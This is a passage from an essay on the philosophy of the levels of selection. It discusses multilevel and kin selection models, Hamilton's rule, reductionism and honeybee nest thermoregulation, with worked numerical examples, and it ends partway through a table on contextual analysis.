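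Bourrat (2023), in *Multilevel selection 1, multilevel selection 2, and the Price equation*, gives a case in which MLS1 and MLS2 rank groups differently. One type of group always produces two daughter groups with three times the parent's membership in total, so a group of 30 produces two groups of 45. The other type produces three daughter groups with twice the parent's membership in total, so a group of 30 produces three groups of 20. The first type is fitter by MLS1 because it produces more individuals (90 rather than 60), and the second is fitter by MLS2 because it produces more groups.

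Bourrat wants to show how special such cases are. If the groups kept to this pattern, those of the first type would grow without limit, and those of the second would have less than one member each by the ninth generation. Okasha holds that MLS1 and MLS2 are distinct causal processes, each of which either occurs or does not. Bourrat replies that a group made up only of its members cannot succeed in the long run independently of them. He argues that the members' success and the group's must be related, even if nobody knows how, and that when the two measures disagree, it is usually because researchers took them over different periods or in different environments. On his account, MLS1 and MLS2 are two incomplete perspectives on one process.

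Bourrat's argument is strong where group size affects a group's prospects, as it nearly always does, but it concerns long-run fitness. Researchers usually have data from a few generations, over which the number of members and the number of daughter groups can diverge, as in the example. Someone who has measured only one still cannot infer the other without knowing how groups form. Bourrat accepts that the distinction is useful in practice.

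### How much group selection makes a group adaptation

Defenders and critics of group selection disagree about how strong group selection must be before a trait counts as an adaptation of the group. Sober and Wilson want to reserve the term "group adaptation" for traits that evolved because group selection dominated, which Clarke interprets as more than half of the total selection. Altruism in the two groups of ten would pass this test because, ignoring signs, selection between groups makes up 0.072 of the total of 0.104, or about 69 per cent.

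The biologists Andy Gardner and Alan Grafen, from the kin selection tradition, set a much stricter test. They accept that selection can act on groups and that Price's split can measure it, but they hold that a group has adaptations only if there is no selection within it, either because its members are genetically identical or because some mechanism suppresses competition among them. Gardner later allowed a negligible amount of selection within the group. They set this test because an organism's parts all seem to serve one purpose, and they think a group can show this unity only when its members have stopped competing. Under their test, the altruists' 0.032 disadvantage within groups rules out a group adaptation.

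Sober and Wilson accused Gardner and Grafen of inconsistency for saying both that groups can have adaptations and that all adaptations belong to individuals. If a group can have adaptations only when selection on individuals is absent, it is unclear how the individuals could have any. Clarke traces the puzzle to two meanings of "individual selection". It can mean selection of individuals against other members of their group, which is −0.032 in the example, or selection on individuals across the whole population, which is +0.040. A group could lack the first kind while the second continued, so the two claims can be consistent, although Clarke thinks this requires some radical reinterpretation of what Gardner and Grafen wrote.

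Gardner and Grafen object to Sober and Wilson's account of policing, by which both sides mean any mechanism that limits competition within a unit. Sober and Wilson describe individuals that punish cheaters to their own disadvantage. Because of that disadvantage, punishment cannot spread by selection within the group, so they conclude that it evolved by selection between groups and is a group adaptation. Gardner and Grafen reply that this gets the order backwards, since a group cannot have adaptations until policing is in place. Clarke answers that their objection follows only from their own definition of group adaptation. If a group adaptation requires only that most of the selection be between groups, Clarke argues, punishment can evolve first and reduce conflict afterwards.

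Much of this dispute is about where to apply a word, and Lloyd's distinction between two senses of adaptation helps to narrow it. The altruists were present from the start, and one generation of selection has only made them more common, so their increase is at most a selection-product adaptation. Adopting either threshold leaves open whether selection between groups can also accumulate small changes into something like the beaks of Darwin's finches.

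### Two research traditions

Lloyd argues in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that people talk past one another about group selection largely because they belong to two schools that ask different questions. She calls them the Evolutionary Change school and the Adaptationist or kin selection school.

The Evolutionary Change school descends from Sewall Wright and from the methods of plant and animal breeders. Its members take a population as it is and ask how its traits will change. Wright saw that many species live in small, partly separate groups, where the response to selection depends on migration and on how genes interact. The school also studies how organisms affect one another. If a hen's aggression lowers her cage-mates' survival, and aggression is heritable, then part of each hen's environment can evolve. Such effects can speed up, slow down or even reverse the response to selection.

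The Adaptationist school grew out of game theory and the work of the geneticist Ronald Fisher, who modelled large, freely mixing populations. Its members ask what a trait is for. They typically begin with a trait that looks well designed for a group but harmful to the individual, such as self-sacrifice, and then look for a process of kin selection that could have produced it. To do this, they are willing to leave out interactions among genes.

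The difference affects what each school believes group selection can do. Maynard Smith thought group selection needed small groups, little migration and the rapid extinction of groups in which a selfish variant had appeared. Many models in his tradition assume that migrants from all groups mix completely before founding new ones. The new groups then differ only by chance, and they differ much only if they are small. If a new group's founders all come from one old group, they carry its distinctive traits, and large differences between groups can persist. Lloyd reports that biologists of the Evolutionary Change school have produced models, laboratory experiments and field studies that violate each of the conditions Maynard Smith thought necessary.

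The myxoma virus is a case where the question biologists asked affected the evidence they collected. Some biologists disputed Lewontin's explanation of why the virus grew milder, since ordinary selection among individual virus particles could have the same effect. In 1986 Lloyd pointed out that nobody could decide between the two explanations without knowing whether a rabbit was usually infected by one strain or several, which had not been established. She blamed Williams's principle of preferring the lowest level that suffices, because it gave biologists no reason to gather that evidence. Williams was persuaded, and in a 1990 review of her book he wrote that her analysis of group selection in this case made "more sense than any other I have seen".

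The schools also tell the history differently. D. S. Wilson and the entomologist E. O. Wilson describe multilevel selection as the revival of an idea that biologists rejected in the 1960s. Lloyd sees a continuous line of research that began with Wright's papers of the 1930s and that the critics of group selection overlooked.

Her account favours the Evolutionary Change school. Although she says the two approaches are complementary, she attributes some of the other school's general claims to ignorance of experiments, and she calls Williams's principle dogmatic as biologists usually apply it. She has good reason to ask for measurements in place of assumptions. She has less support when she says the supposed equivalence of kin selection and multilevel models rests on mistakes about the models, since Clarke reports that most specialists now accept that the two are mathematically equivalent.

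## The view that the levels are interchangeable descriptions

If kin selection and multilevel models are mathematically equivalent, their proponents may agree about what happened in a population and differ only in how they describe it. Pluralists think this is often the case, and that biologists should choose whichever description is more useful for their question.

### Kerr and Godfrey-Smith's translation

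Kerr and Godfrey-Smith (2002), in *Individualist and Multi-level Perspectives on Selection in Structured Populations*, work out the argument for a population of two types, A and B. Each generation, individuals gather in groups of n members and copy themselves. How many copies an individual makes depends on its own type and the make-up of its group. The groups then dissolve, the parents die and the offspring form new groups.

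An individualist model assigns fitness only to individuals and treats the group as part of each member's environment. For a group with i members of type A, it needs two numbers:

- α is the expected number of offspring of each A.
- β is the expected number of offspring of each B.

A multilevel model assigns fitness to the group and records how the types share it:

- π is the total number of offspring the group produces.
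- φ is the fraction of those offspring that are A.

Anyone who has one pair of numbers can calculate the other:

π = iα + (n − i)β and φ = iα / π

α = φπ / i and β = (1 − φ)π / (n − i)

In the two groups of ten from the previous section, with altruists as type A, the numbers are:

| | First group (8 altruists) | Second group (2 altruists) |
|---|---|---|
| α, offspring per altruist | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| β, offspring per non-altruist | 1.8 | 1.2 |
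| π, offspring of the group | 16.4 | 11.6 |
| φ, altruists' share of them | 0.780 | 0.172 |

The first group produces (8 × 1.6) + (2 × 1.8), or 16.4, offspring, of which 12.8, or 78 per cent, are altruists. Conversely, 78 per cent of 16.4 is 12.8, which divided among eight altruists gives 1.6 each. The numbers of offspring per individual therefore contain the same information as the group's output and the percentage of altruists in it.

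The translation also works for genes if one treats a genotype as a group of two genes. Sterelny and Kitcher gave the individualist description when they counted a gene's partner as part of its environment. In the multilevel description, a male mouse with one copy of the *t* haplotype is a group in which φ for that haplotype is at least 0.9 instead of the usual 0.5.

The individualist model has to let a type's fitness vary from group to group, because the groups' outputs can't be calculated from the altruists' overall average of 1.48 alone. Both models also require the frequency of each kind of group, and predicting more than one generation ahead requires a rule for how groups form. If groups form at random, the frequency of A is enough to calculate how common each kind of group will be. Otherwise, researchers have to study how the organisms come together. An individualist therefore needs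 to know as much about groups as a multilevel theorist does.

The two descriptions contain the same information, but each makes different facts easy to see. Sober and Wilson's definition of altruism is simple to state in terms of groups. It requires that altruists' share fall in every mixed group and that a group's output rise with its number of altruists. But a trait that meets this definition can either spread or decline when groups form at random.

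The individualist description makes it easier to tell which will happen. Suppose a newcomer joins nine others, i of them altruists, and can choose whether to be an altruist. Under the fitness rule of the example, it would have 0.9 + i/10 offspring as an altruist and 1 + i/10 otherwise. Altruism is the worse choice whatever i is, so altruists decline in randomly formed groups. If altruism took away 0.05 offspring instead of 0.2, the newcomer would do better as an altruist, because it would get back 0.1 from its own contribution. Altruism would then spread even in random groups, although altruists would still have fewer offspring than the non-altruists in every mixed group. David Sloan Wilson calls altruism strong if it leaves the altruist with fewer offspring than it would otherwise have, and weak if it leaves the altruist with more.

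Kerr and Godfrey-Smith recommend switching between the two descriptions, even when thinking about a single case. They call their position "gestalt-switching pluralism", after drawings that one can see in two ways. They leave aside whether group selection is a causal force, the question that matters most to Sober and Wilson.

### The same total from relatedness

Hamilton's rule gives a further description of the two groups of ten. Relatedness here is 0.36, the gap between altruists and non-altruists in the average share of altruists in their groups. One can also calculate it by dividing the variance in altruists' share between groups by the variance among individuals, 0.09/0.25. The benefit is 1, because fitness rises by 1 as the share of altruists goes from zero to one, and the cost is 0.2, so rb − c is 0.16. Multiplying this by the variance among individuals gives the strength of selection:

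0.25 × (0.36 − 0.2) = 0.040

This is the same covariance that the Price equation gave, but kin selection theory divides it differently:

| | For altruism | Against altruism | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilevel selection | 0.072 (between groups) | −0.032 (within groups) | 0.040 |
| Kin selection | 0.090 (benefit) | −0.050 (cost) | 0.040 |

The figures differ because the multilevel account splits the cost of altruism between two terms. Altruists' sacrifices lower the output of the groups in which altruists are common, which reduces the between-group term by 0.018. The remaining 0.032 appears as selection within groups.

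Kin selection theorists can also choose whether to count the help an altruist gives itself. The benefit of 1 includes the 0.1 that each altruist provides to itself. If they count only help to others, the cost falls to 0.1, the benefit to 0.9 and relatedness to 0.289, but rb − c is still 0.16. The biologist Steven Frank, quoted in Krupp's *Three Paths Through the Levels of Selection* (2024), concluded that such partitions are "simply notational conventions and tools of reasoning", and that the choice among them is partly a matter of taste.

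If Frank is right, Sober and Wilson's test for a group adaptation faces some difficulty. Altruism passed the test because selection between groups made up 69 per cent of the total, but that percentage exists only in the multilevel partition. Anyone who treats it as a fact about the population has to justify dividing the total that way.

The translation also has a limit. Godfrey-Smith, who helped develop it, argues in *Local Interaction, Multilevel Selection, and Evolutionary Transitions* (2006) that multilevel terms do not properly describe populations in which individuals have neighbours but no groups. In a long row of plants, for example, each plant might affect only the plants on either side of it. Altruism can evolve there if altruists tend to grow next to altruists, and Hamilton's rule applies because it needs only a measure of how alike neighbours are. A biologist could draw a boundary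 after every tenth plant and the Price equation would still balance, but the plants on either side of a boundary would affect each other as much as any other neighbours do.

### How general Hamilton's rule is

The equivalence is easy to show in the two-group example because an altruist has the same effect wherever it lives. Biologists have argued bitterly over more complicated cases. In *The Evolution of Eusociality*, a 2010 *Nature* paper on how insect colonies with sterile workers evolved, Martin Nowak, Corina Tarnita and E. O. Wilson argued that kin selection theory depends on restrictive assumptions, such as that the effects of different individuals' behaviour simply add up, and that standard models of natural selection make it unnecessary. They also thought that high relatedness was more a consequence of colony life than a cause of it. The next year, 137 biologists replied in *Nature*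 that kin selection theory is as general as the theory of natural selection, and pointed to its success in predicting sex ratios, among other things.

The economist Matthijs van Veelen has argued that much of the disagreement over the generality of Hamilton's rule depends on what "benefit" and "cost" mean. *Can Hamilton's rule be violated?* (van Veelen 2018) compares two methods of defining them. The regression method finds the numbers that best fit the relation between individuals' fitness and their own and their partners' behaviour, and the rule always holds for these numbers. The counterfactual method uses the number of offspring individuals would have had if one of them had behaved differently, and the rule can then fail.

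A standard game, the Prisoner's Dilemma, shows the difference. Individuals meet in pairs and either cooperate or defect. Two cooperators have 3 offspring each and two defectors 1 each, while a defector who meets a cooperator has 5 and the cooperator has none. Cooperating therefore costs an individual 1 offspring if its partner defects and 2 if its partner cooperates. With a relatedness of 0.4, the regression method gives:

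| Cooperators' share of the population | Benefit | Cost | rb − c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.67 | 1.33 | +0.14 |
| 50% | 3.50 | 1.50 | −0.10 |

Cooperators average 0.14 more offspring than defectors when they are rare and 0.10 fewer when they are half the population, and the rule is right in both cases. The benefit and the cost differ between the two cases, even though the game is the same, because they are averages that depend on the mix of pairs, much like the average fitness of the sickle-cell gene, and not the effects of any particular act of cooperation.

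Van Veelen (2025), in *The general version of Hamilton's rule*, responds by letting the rule have more terms. In this game, two cooperators each have 1 offspring fewer than the separate effects of their behaviour would add up to. If the rule includes a term for this loss, the benefit stays at 4 and the cost at 1. When cooperators are 10 per cent of the population, a cooperator's partner also cooperates 46 per cent of the time, and the rule gives:

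(0.4 × 4) − 1 − 0.46 = 0.14

At 50 per cent, the last number is 0.7 and the result is again −0.10. *Embracing the complexity of cooperation*, a commentary published alongside the paper, credits David Queller with suggesting nonlinear regressions in 1985 and van Veelen with a framework that covers any interaction between two organisms.

Each model of how behaviour affects fitness has its own version of Hamilton's rule. Van Veelen (2024) argues in *The generalized version of Hamilton's rule* that every version correctly predicts when altruism will spread, whichever model is true. A correct prediction is therefore not evidence that a rule's benefits and costs are the real ones. To find those, researchers have to learn how fitness depends on behaviour in the species they are studying.

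In *The science of sacrifice* (University of Amsterdam, 2025), van Veelen claims that this closes the debate. It does partly support both sides of the 2011 exchange. The 137 biologists were right that a version of Hamilton's rule always holds, and the critics were right that the simple version does not always describe what the behaviour does. But it doesn't settle whether to speak of individuals or groups. The same game can be described by the output of each pair, which is 6 for two cooperators, 5 for a mixed pair and 2 for two defectors.

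### Whether equal predictions mean equal causes

The altruists in the groups of ten might help the other members by feeding them, or they might build a windbreak that shelters everyone in the group. Either could produce exactly the fitnesses in the example, and therefore the same values for every quantity in the multilevel and kin selection accounts. But a storm that flattened the windbreak would end its benefit even if all the altruists were still there, while the benefit of being fed doesn't depend on a windbreak.

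Okasha made the general argument in 2016 with causal graphs, diagrams with arrows from causes to effects. If arrows run directly from one individual's behaviour to another's fitness, as with feeding, kin selection is the better representation. If they run through a feature of the group, as with the windbreak, multilevel selection may be better. Both accounts still give the right change in gene frequencies. Okasha concludes that they are formally equivalent, but that one can represent the causes better in a particular case.

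Krupp reaches a similar conclusion by comparing altruism with spite, which harms others at a cost to the actor. In a population of fixed size, a gene that increases the number of offspring some individuals have must reduce the number others have. Altruism and spite therefore have the same overall result, since in both some individuals gain and others lose. But an adaptation for feeding relatives is very different from one for poisoning strangers. Selection shaped each through its direct effects, so a description that omits those effects cannot explain the difference.

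Sober is a realist about levels, meaning he thinks there is a fact about where selection acts. He and Wilson accept that one process can be represented in several equivalent ways, and that choosing among them is a matter of convention. But they don't think convention settles which processes occur in nature. Selection between groups may be strong in one species and absent in another, whatever notation is used. They also objected to how Kerr and Godfrey-Smith divided the numbers, because a multilevel theorist can use individual fitnesses too. If so, the translation is between two ways of recording facts that multilevel theory already uses, not between rival theories. This seems right, but it also means Sober and Wilson cannot dismiss an explanation merely because it assigns fitness only to individuals. They replied that they had never claimed such explanations always fail.

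Bourrat, in *Facts, Conventions, and the Levels of Selection* (2021), is also a realist, though he regards MLS1 and MLS2 as two perspectives on one process. He holds that a level of selection is genuine when the entities at that level are functional units, which requires their parts to work together so that their combined effect differs from the sum of their separate contributions. The two groups of ten would probably fail this test, because each altruist adds 0.8 offspring to its group's output whichever group it is in. Sober and Wilson count the same groups as a clear case of group selection. Realists thus agree that there is a fact about the level of selection but disagree about which criterion identifies it.

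Okasha considers three arguments for pluralism. The first is that there may be no objective facts about causes, but that doubt would apply to every science and is no special reason for pluralism about levels. The second appeals to the equivalence of the models, and Okasha rejects it because equivalent models can differ in how well they represent causes. He takes more seriously the third, which appeals to the way living things are organised. If animals interact only slightly more within clusters than between them, there may be no fact about whether the clusters are groups, and so none about whether selection acts on groups. This pluralism applies only to unclear cases and gives no reason to doubt that a worm is a unit distinct from the mitochondria inside it.

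Because the models are mathematically equivalent, a biologist can use whichever makes a prediction easier, and a correct prediction from one is not evidence against the other. Predicting the spread of altruism with Hamilton's rule does not show whether groups played a causal part, and neither does finding a positive between-group term in the Price equation. To find out, researchers have to change something about the groups, such as who lives together or what the members share, and see whose fitness changes.

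## The view that each level needs an explanation of its own

Even if an experiment on groups showed that selection among them had produced a trait, it would not show how the groups' members bring the trait about. On the fourth position, these are separate questions, and an answer at one level does not replace an answer at another. The position's best-known defenders, Dawkins and Dennett, are both reductionists. They think that living things consist of nothing but their parts and that selection explains why living things look designed, but they object to explanations that jump from the top level straight to the bottom.

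### One level at a time

In *The Blind Watchmaker* (1986), Dawkins describes an approach he calls hierarchical reductionism, which explains a complex thing by its parts one level down, then explains those parts by theirs, and so on down to particles. An engineer might explain a steam engine by showing how the boiler, the cylinder, the piston and the governor that regulates the steam work together to drive it, and then explain the governor by its own parts. An account of a car in terms of quarks would be correct in principle but useless to anyone who wanted to understand cars.

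Skipping levels can also produce false predictions. In another of Dawkins's examples, a dead bird thrown into the air follows the curve that physics predicts for a body of its mass and wind resistance. A live bird flies away without breaking any physical law, but predicting its path requires knowing that it has wings and muscles.

In *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995), Dennett uses the images of skyhooks and cranes to draw a similar distinction. A skyhook, an imaginary hook that hangs from nothing, represents any explanation that relies on a miracle or a pre-existing mind. A crane, which stands on the ground, represents a product of earlier evolution that speeds up later evolution, such as sexual reproduction. Good reductionists, in Dennett's terms, explain everything without skyhooks. Greedy reductionists try to do without cranes too, and skip whole levels of theory in their hurry to explain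 everything from the foundation. Dennett condemns greedy reductionism only when it misrepresents the facts. He fears, among other things, that it will lead people to deny that the higher levels are real.

Wimsatt (2006), in *Aggregate, composed, and evolved systems*, describes a real case of greedy reductionism, although Dawkins says that nobody is a reductionist in any sense worth opposing. Theorists who modelled group selection started from genes and individual organisms, and made simplifying assumptions that suited questions about those levels. One of these assumptions amounted to saying that groups did not exist, so group selection had little effect in their models. Wimsatt recommends working back and forth between levels to check that a simplification at the lower level has not removed the thing one set out to study.

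His advice also corrects an overly strict reading of Dawkins's rule. Sometimes an explanation has to go up a level, because an organism's fitness depends on its surroundings as well as its parts. Causes can also skip levels, as when the decay of an atom sets off a nuclear chain reaction, an example mentioned by Robertson and Wilson (2024) in *Levels of Explanation*. "One level down" is therefore better as advice on where to look first than as a law.

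### Three meanings of "reductionism"

People who argue about reductionism and the levels of selection may have any of three claims in mind, which Okasha separates:

- The parts of a whole, and their interactions, explain what the whole does.
- Biologists should prefer explanations that appeal to selection at lower levels.
- Selection at one level reduces to selection at another, so that selection among groups, for example, is really selection among individuals or genes.

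Someone can accept the first claim and reject the second. A biologist can explain everything a bee colony does by the behaviour of its workers, and still think that this behaviour evolved because some colonies outcompeted others. The reverse is also possible. Vitalists denied that the parts of an organism fully explain it, because they believed that a non-physical force governs living things. But a vitalist could agree with Williams that selection acts mostly among individuals and rarely among groups.

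The third claim is independent of the other two. A pluralist who thinks that every group-level description translates into an individual-level one may have no preference for the lower level. The translation also doesn't explain how a group works, since it only converts one set of fitnesses into another. The second and third claims are also in tension. Williams held that selection among groups is usually much weaker than selection among individuals, and this comparison makes sense only if they are different processes rather than two descriptions of the same one.

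### When a whole is a mere aggregate

People often defend reductionism by saying that a whole is nothing but its parts. Wimsatt thinks this is right for some properties and wrong for most. He gives four conditions that a property of a whole must meet to be a mere aggregate of the properties of its parts:

1. Substitution: the property stays the same if the parts are in a different order or equivalent parts take their place. The stability of a pile of rocks fails this condition, because the same rocks in another arrangement may collapse.
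2. Size: adding or removing parts changes how much of the property there is, but not its character. Fissile material fails, because enough of it in one place starts a chain reaction.
3. Regrouping: the property survives taking the whole apart and putting the parts back together in other combinations. The rock pile fails again.
4. No cooperation or inhibition: the parts do not help or hinder one another in producing the property. Haemoglobin fails, because its four subunits take up and release oxygen more efficiently together than they would separately.

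Mass meets all four conditions. Even volume does not, since salt and water can take up less room together than apart.

Whether a property counts as an aggregate of the parts' properties can depend on which arrangements of the parts one considers. The total amplification of several ideal amplifiers connected in series is the product of their separate amplifications, so their order makes no difference. Order can matter if some are connected in parallel, and it matters for real amplifiers even in series, because they distort signals that are too weak or too strong. Wimsatt thinks scientists often forget such restrictions and therefore see more aggregates in nature than there are.

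On Wimsatt's account, a property that fails any of the conditions for aggregativity is emergent, but the system's parts may still explain it. An electronic oscillator consists of a coil, a capacitor, a resistor and a voltage source, none of which oscillates alone. Theory still predicts the circuit's frequency from the properties of its parts and how they connect.

### Steady temperature in honeybee nests

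Honeybee brood develops best at about 35 °C. Workers cool the nest by fanning warm air out and evaporating water, and warm it by huddling and working their flight muscles. No bee directs the others, and each worker starts a task when the stimulus, here the temperature, passes her own threshold. The queen mates with many males, so a colony's workers have many fathers.

Jones, Myerscough and colleagues (2004) found in *Honey bee nest thermoregulation* that brood temperature tends to be steadier in colonies with several fathers than in colonies with one. An adaptation of the study for Dutch beekeepers, *Genetische diversiteit belangrijk voor stabiele temperatuur van broednest* (2005), describes three experiments.

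The first experiment compared four colonies whose queens had received sperm from a single male with four whose queens had mated naturally. The team gave the colonies equal amounts of brood and equal numbers of workers, then recorded brood temperatures for four weeks. Both groups averaged 35 °C, but temperatures ranged from 33.8 to 36.2 °C in the single-father colonies and only from 34.6 to 35.4 °C in the others. In the second experiment, the team heated the room to 40 °C for an hour, and temperatures fluctuated almost four times as much in the single-father colonies as in the others.

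These comparisons leave some doubt about the cause, because the first set of queens had been artificially inseminated and the second had not. The third experiment bears more directly on the mechanism. The team warmed the room around two colonies with five fathers each, sampled the workers fanning at the entrance, and used DNA to identify their fathers. In one colony, the daughters of two fathers hardly fanned, while those of two others were very active. The differences were smaller in the second colony. Workers who rarely fanned at the entrance may have been cooling the nest in some other way, so the samples may not measure their whole contribution.

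A simple model shows why differing thresholds would help. Suppose that a nest with 100 workers warms by 0.5 °C a minute, and that each fanning worker cools it by 0.02 °C a minute. In a uniform colony, every worker fans when the temperature is above 35 °C. In a mixed colony, the thresholds are evenly spread between 34 and 36 °C, so their average is also 35 °C. If both nests start at 35.2 °C, the temperatures are:

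| Minute | Uniform colony | Workers fanning | Mixed colony | Workers fanning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35.2 °C | 100 | 35.2 °C | 60 |
| 1 | 33.7 °C | 0 | 34.5 °C | 25 |
| 2 | 34.2 °C | 0 | 34.5 °C | 25 |
| 3 | 34.7 °C | 0 | 34.5 °C | 25 |
| 4 | 35.2 °C | 100 | 34.5 °C | 25 |

The uniform colony overshoots because all its workers start and stop fanning together, while the mixed colony settles at the temperature where just enough workers are fanning. More realistic simulations by Graham, Myerscough, Jones and colleagues (2006), in *Modelling the role of intracolonial genetic diversity on regulation of brood temperature*, produced patterns much like those in the real colonies, so this mechanism could account for the results, though other mechanisms may contribute.

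With workers as the parts, the steadiness of the nest fails all of Wimsatt's conditions:

- Substitution: replacing the mixed workers with 100 whose thresholds are all exactly 35 °C leaves the average threshold unchanged but makes the temperature swing.
- Size: 20 workers could cool the nest by at most 0.4 °C a minute, so it would keep getting hotter. The colony would have lost control of its temperature altogether.
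- Regrouping: dividing a many-father colony into single-father colonies keeps every worker but produces less steady nests.
- No inhibition: each worker who fans lowers the temperature and so keeps others from starting.

Steadiness is therefore emergent. A description of the average worker would not include it, yet in the model the behaviour of the workers, one level down, explains it entirely.

Selection among colonies might explain a different fact, that queens mate with many males. If colonies with steadier nest temperatures raise more brood and found more daughter colonies, and if daughter queens inherit the tendency to mate often, selection among colonies can spread that tendency. There is some support for this in work by Heather Mattila and Thomas Seeley, who, according to *Discover* magazine, reported in 2007 that genetic diversity makes colonies more productive and raises their fitness.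 But mating with many males also limits inbreeding, so a steady temperature might be a fortuitous benefit in Williams's sense. Measuring how steady nest temperatures are can't show which explanation is right.

Selection also cannot explain the differences that Jones and colleagues measured. The single-father colonies came from the same species as the other colonies and had the same history of selection among colonies, but their nest temperatures were less steady. The range of thresholds among the workers alive at the time explains the difference.

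### Why a trait evolved and how it works

Biologists have a standard way of keeping these questions apart. In 1961, the evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr distinguished proximate causes, which operate within an organism's lifetime, from ultimate causes, which lie in its evolutionary history. Two years later Niko Tinbergen, who studied animal behaviour and later supervised Dawkins's doctorate, divided the subject into four questions. For a fanning bee, they are:

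- What sets off the behaviour? The temperature has passed her threshold.
- How did it develop? Her genes affect her threshold, and her age affects which tasks she takes on.
- What is it good for? It keeps the brood from overheating.
- How did it evolve? The answer lies in the ancestors of honeybees and the selection that acted on them.

The first two questions concern proximate causes, and the other two concern ultimate causes. Both kinds arise at every level. A biologist can ask how a worker's nerves register heat and why that sensitivity evolved, or how a colony stays cool and why colonies of this kind evolved.

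Explanations compete only when they answer the same question. Robertson and Wilson illustrate this with a bushfire. A lightning strike and a discarded match are rival explanations of how it started, but lightning and climate change can both belong to the full explanation. Likewise, selection among colonies and selection among individual bees may be rival explanations of why multiple mating evolved, but selection among colonies and a range of thresholds are not rivals. Some philosophers doubt that factors at two levels can both be causes, a problem known as causal exclusion, but that doubt concerns causes of the same event.

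Although the questions are separate, evidence about how a trait works can rule out a hypothesis about why it evolved. If the differences in threshold were unrelated to workers' fathers, mating with more males would not steady the nest in this way, and selection could not have favoured it for that reason.

### Whether selection explains an individual's traits

A downward inference can go wrong even when the account of selection is correct. In *The Nature of Selection* (1984), Sober imagines a school class that admits only children who can read at a certain level. The admission rule explains why the class contains only good readers, but not why any particular child in it reads well, which depends on how she learned to read. Sober thinks natural selection similarly explains why most zebras are fast, but not why a particular zebra is fast, which depends on the genes it inherited and how it developed.

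The philosopher Karen Neander objected, beginning in 1988, that the comparison leaves out cumulative selection. Selection affects which new combinations of genes can arise, whereas an admission rule does not affect which children are born. Suppose a complex trait requires two mutations, a million animals are born in each generation, and the second mutation occurs in one birth in a million. If only one newborn per generation carries the first mutation, an animal with both will appear about once in a million generations. If selection has already spread the first mutation through the population, one will appear about once a generation. Selection therefore helps explain both how the trait arose and why it became common.

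Sober could accept this and still deny that selection explains why a particular zebra is fast. The disagreement then depends on whether that zebra could have had different parents. If selection had not favoured speed, its parents would probably never have been born, and slower zebras would have lived in its place. If a zebra could not have had other parents, selection affected which zebras exist but did not make this one faster than it would otherwise have been. Someone who thinks it could have had other parents can say that selection explains why this zebra is fast.

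Neander is right about the origin of complex traits, but Sober's caution still matters for inferences from a whole to its parts. Selection among colonies might explain why a colony's workers have a range of fanning thresholds, but not why one worker starts fanning at 34 °C and her half-sister at 36 °C. The two could swap thresholds without affecting the nest, so selection among colonies would not favour either arrangement. Explaining a particular worker's threshold requires looking at her genes and development.

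### Whether higher-level explanations are provisional

The philosopher Alex Rosenberg gives the reductionist's reply in *Darwinian Reductionism* (2006). He holds that explanations in terms of cells, organisms or colonies are incomplete, and that biologists use them because they do not yet know enough or cannot handle the full detail. In his view, molecular biology has to complete these explanations and, where necessary, correct them.

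Part of Rosenberg's case is widely accepted. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reductionism in Biology* says that biologists and philosophers now generally agree that each organism consists of nothing but molecules and their interactions. But it adds that this does not imply that research should always aim at the lowest level, or that knowledge of higher levels reduces to knowledge of lower ones. Rosenberg therefore needs a further argument that molecular explanations are better.

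A standard test case comes from genetics. Genes on different chromosomes usually pass to offspring independently of one another, because chromosomes pair up and then separate when the body makes eggs and sperm. Kitcher argued in 1984 that describing the molecules involved would not improve this explanation, because any process that paired and separated the chromosomes in the same way would have the same result, whatever its chemistry. A follower of Rosenberg can reply that the explanation leaves open why chromosomes pair and separate, and why the process sometimes fails. Those are good questions, and answering them does require going down a level.

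Differences in the bees' thresholds for fanning likewise explain why conditions in the nest stay steady, but not why the thresholds differ. Molecular biology might explain that. It might also correct the account, for instance by showing that what looks like one threshold is really two separate responses, one to heat and one to humidity. Biologists could also correct the account without studying a lower level, simply by watching the bees. If they found that workers who seldom fan at the entrance were evaporating water inside, they would have to revise their picture of the division of labour.

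Two colonies might also have the same range of thresholds for different molecular reasons. A complete molecular account of each would be correct, but neither alone would show that colonies with the same range and cooling power keep their nests equally steady, whatever produces the range. Sober warned in 1999 against concluding too much from such arguments. He argued that the molecular account of each colony is still an explanation, and that whether to prefer its greater detail or the colony-level account's greater generality depends partly on one's interests.

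Higher-level explanations are therefore provisional in the ordinary sense that new findings may change them. Rosenberg's stronger claim, that they are stand-ins for molecular explanations, fits the bees less well. To predict whether a nest will overheat, a molecular biologist would have to use each worker's chemistry to work out the temperature at which that worker starts to fan, then count how many start at each temperature. That count is the range of thresholds, so the molecular prediction would use the higher-level explanation rather than replace it.

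## Telling selection at a level from a by-product of another level

Even at a single level, a trait can be correlated with fitness without causing it. If dark animals hide better from predators and also happen to be heavier, heavy animals will leave more offspring, although their weight doesn't help them. Okasha raises the same problem between levels. When groups with more of some trait produce more offspring, selection may be acting on the groups, or only on individuals, with the groups' success as a side effect. He calls the correlation in the second case a cross-level by-product, and Williams's fleet herd of deer is an example.

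Selection at a higher level can also produce by-products at a lower one. In the two groups of ten, altruists averaged more offspring than non-altruists only because most altruists lived in the more productive group, so the link between altruism and individual fitness was a by-product of selection between the groups.

### Two ways of dividing the same change

The Price equation cannot distinguish selection at one level from a by-product of selection at another. Sober (2008), in *A Philosopher Looks at the Units of Selection*, imagines two groups of zebras, one entirely fast and one entirely slow, with the fast group less likely to die out. All the variation in fitness lies between the groups, so the equation attributes the whole change to group selection, even if each zebra's survival depends only on its own speed.

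The same thing happens in mixed herds. Take the two groups of ten again, but with fast zebras in place of altruists, eight in the first herd and two in the second. A is now 1 for a fast zebra and 0 for a slow one, and P is the share of fast zebras in the herd. Speed helps only the zebra that has it:

fitness = 1 + 0.5A

The first herd averages 1.4 offspring per member and the second 1.1. The Price equation therefore assigns 0.045 to selection between herds and 0.080 to selection within them. More than a third of the selection seems to act on herds, although the herd a zebra lives in has no effect on how many offspring it has.

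In 1987 Heisler and Damuth proposed a different method, contextual analysis, which social scientists were already using. It is a regression of individual fitness on the individual's own trait and on its group's average:

fitness = constant + c₁A + c₂P

- c₁ is the difference an individual's own trait makes when the group's average stays the same.
- c₂ is the difference the group's average makes when the individual's own trait stays the same.

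A fast zebra has 1.5 offspring in either herd and a slow one has 1.0, so c₁ is 0.5 and c₂ is zero. In this case, contextual analysis correctly attributes all 0.125 to individuals.

Thies and Watson (2021), in *Identifying Causes of Social Evolution*, set out how the two methods are related. With a variance of 0.25 among individuals and 0.09 between groups, as in the herds, the formulas are:

| | Group selection | Individual selection |
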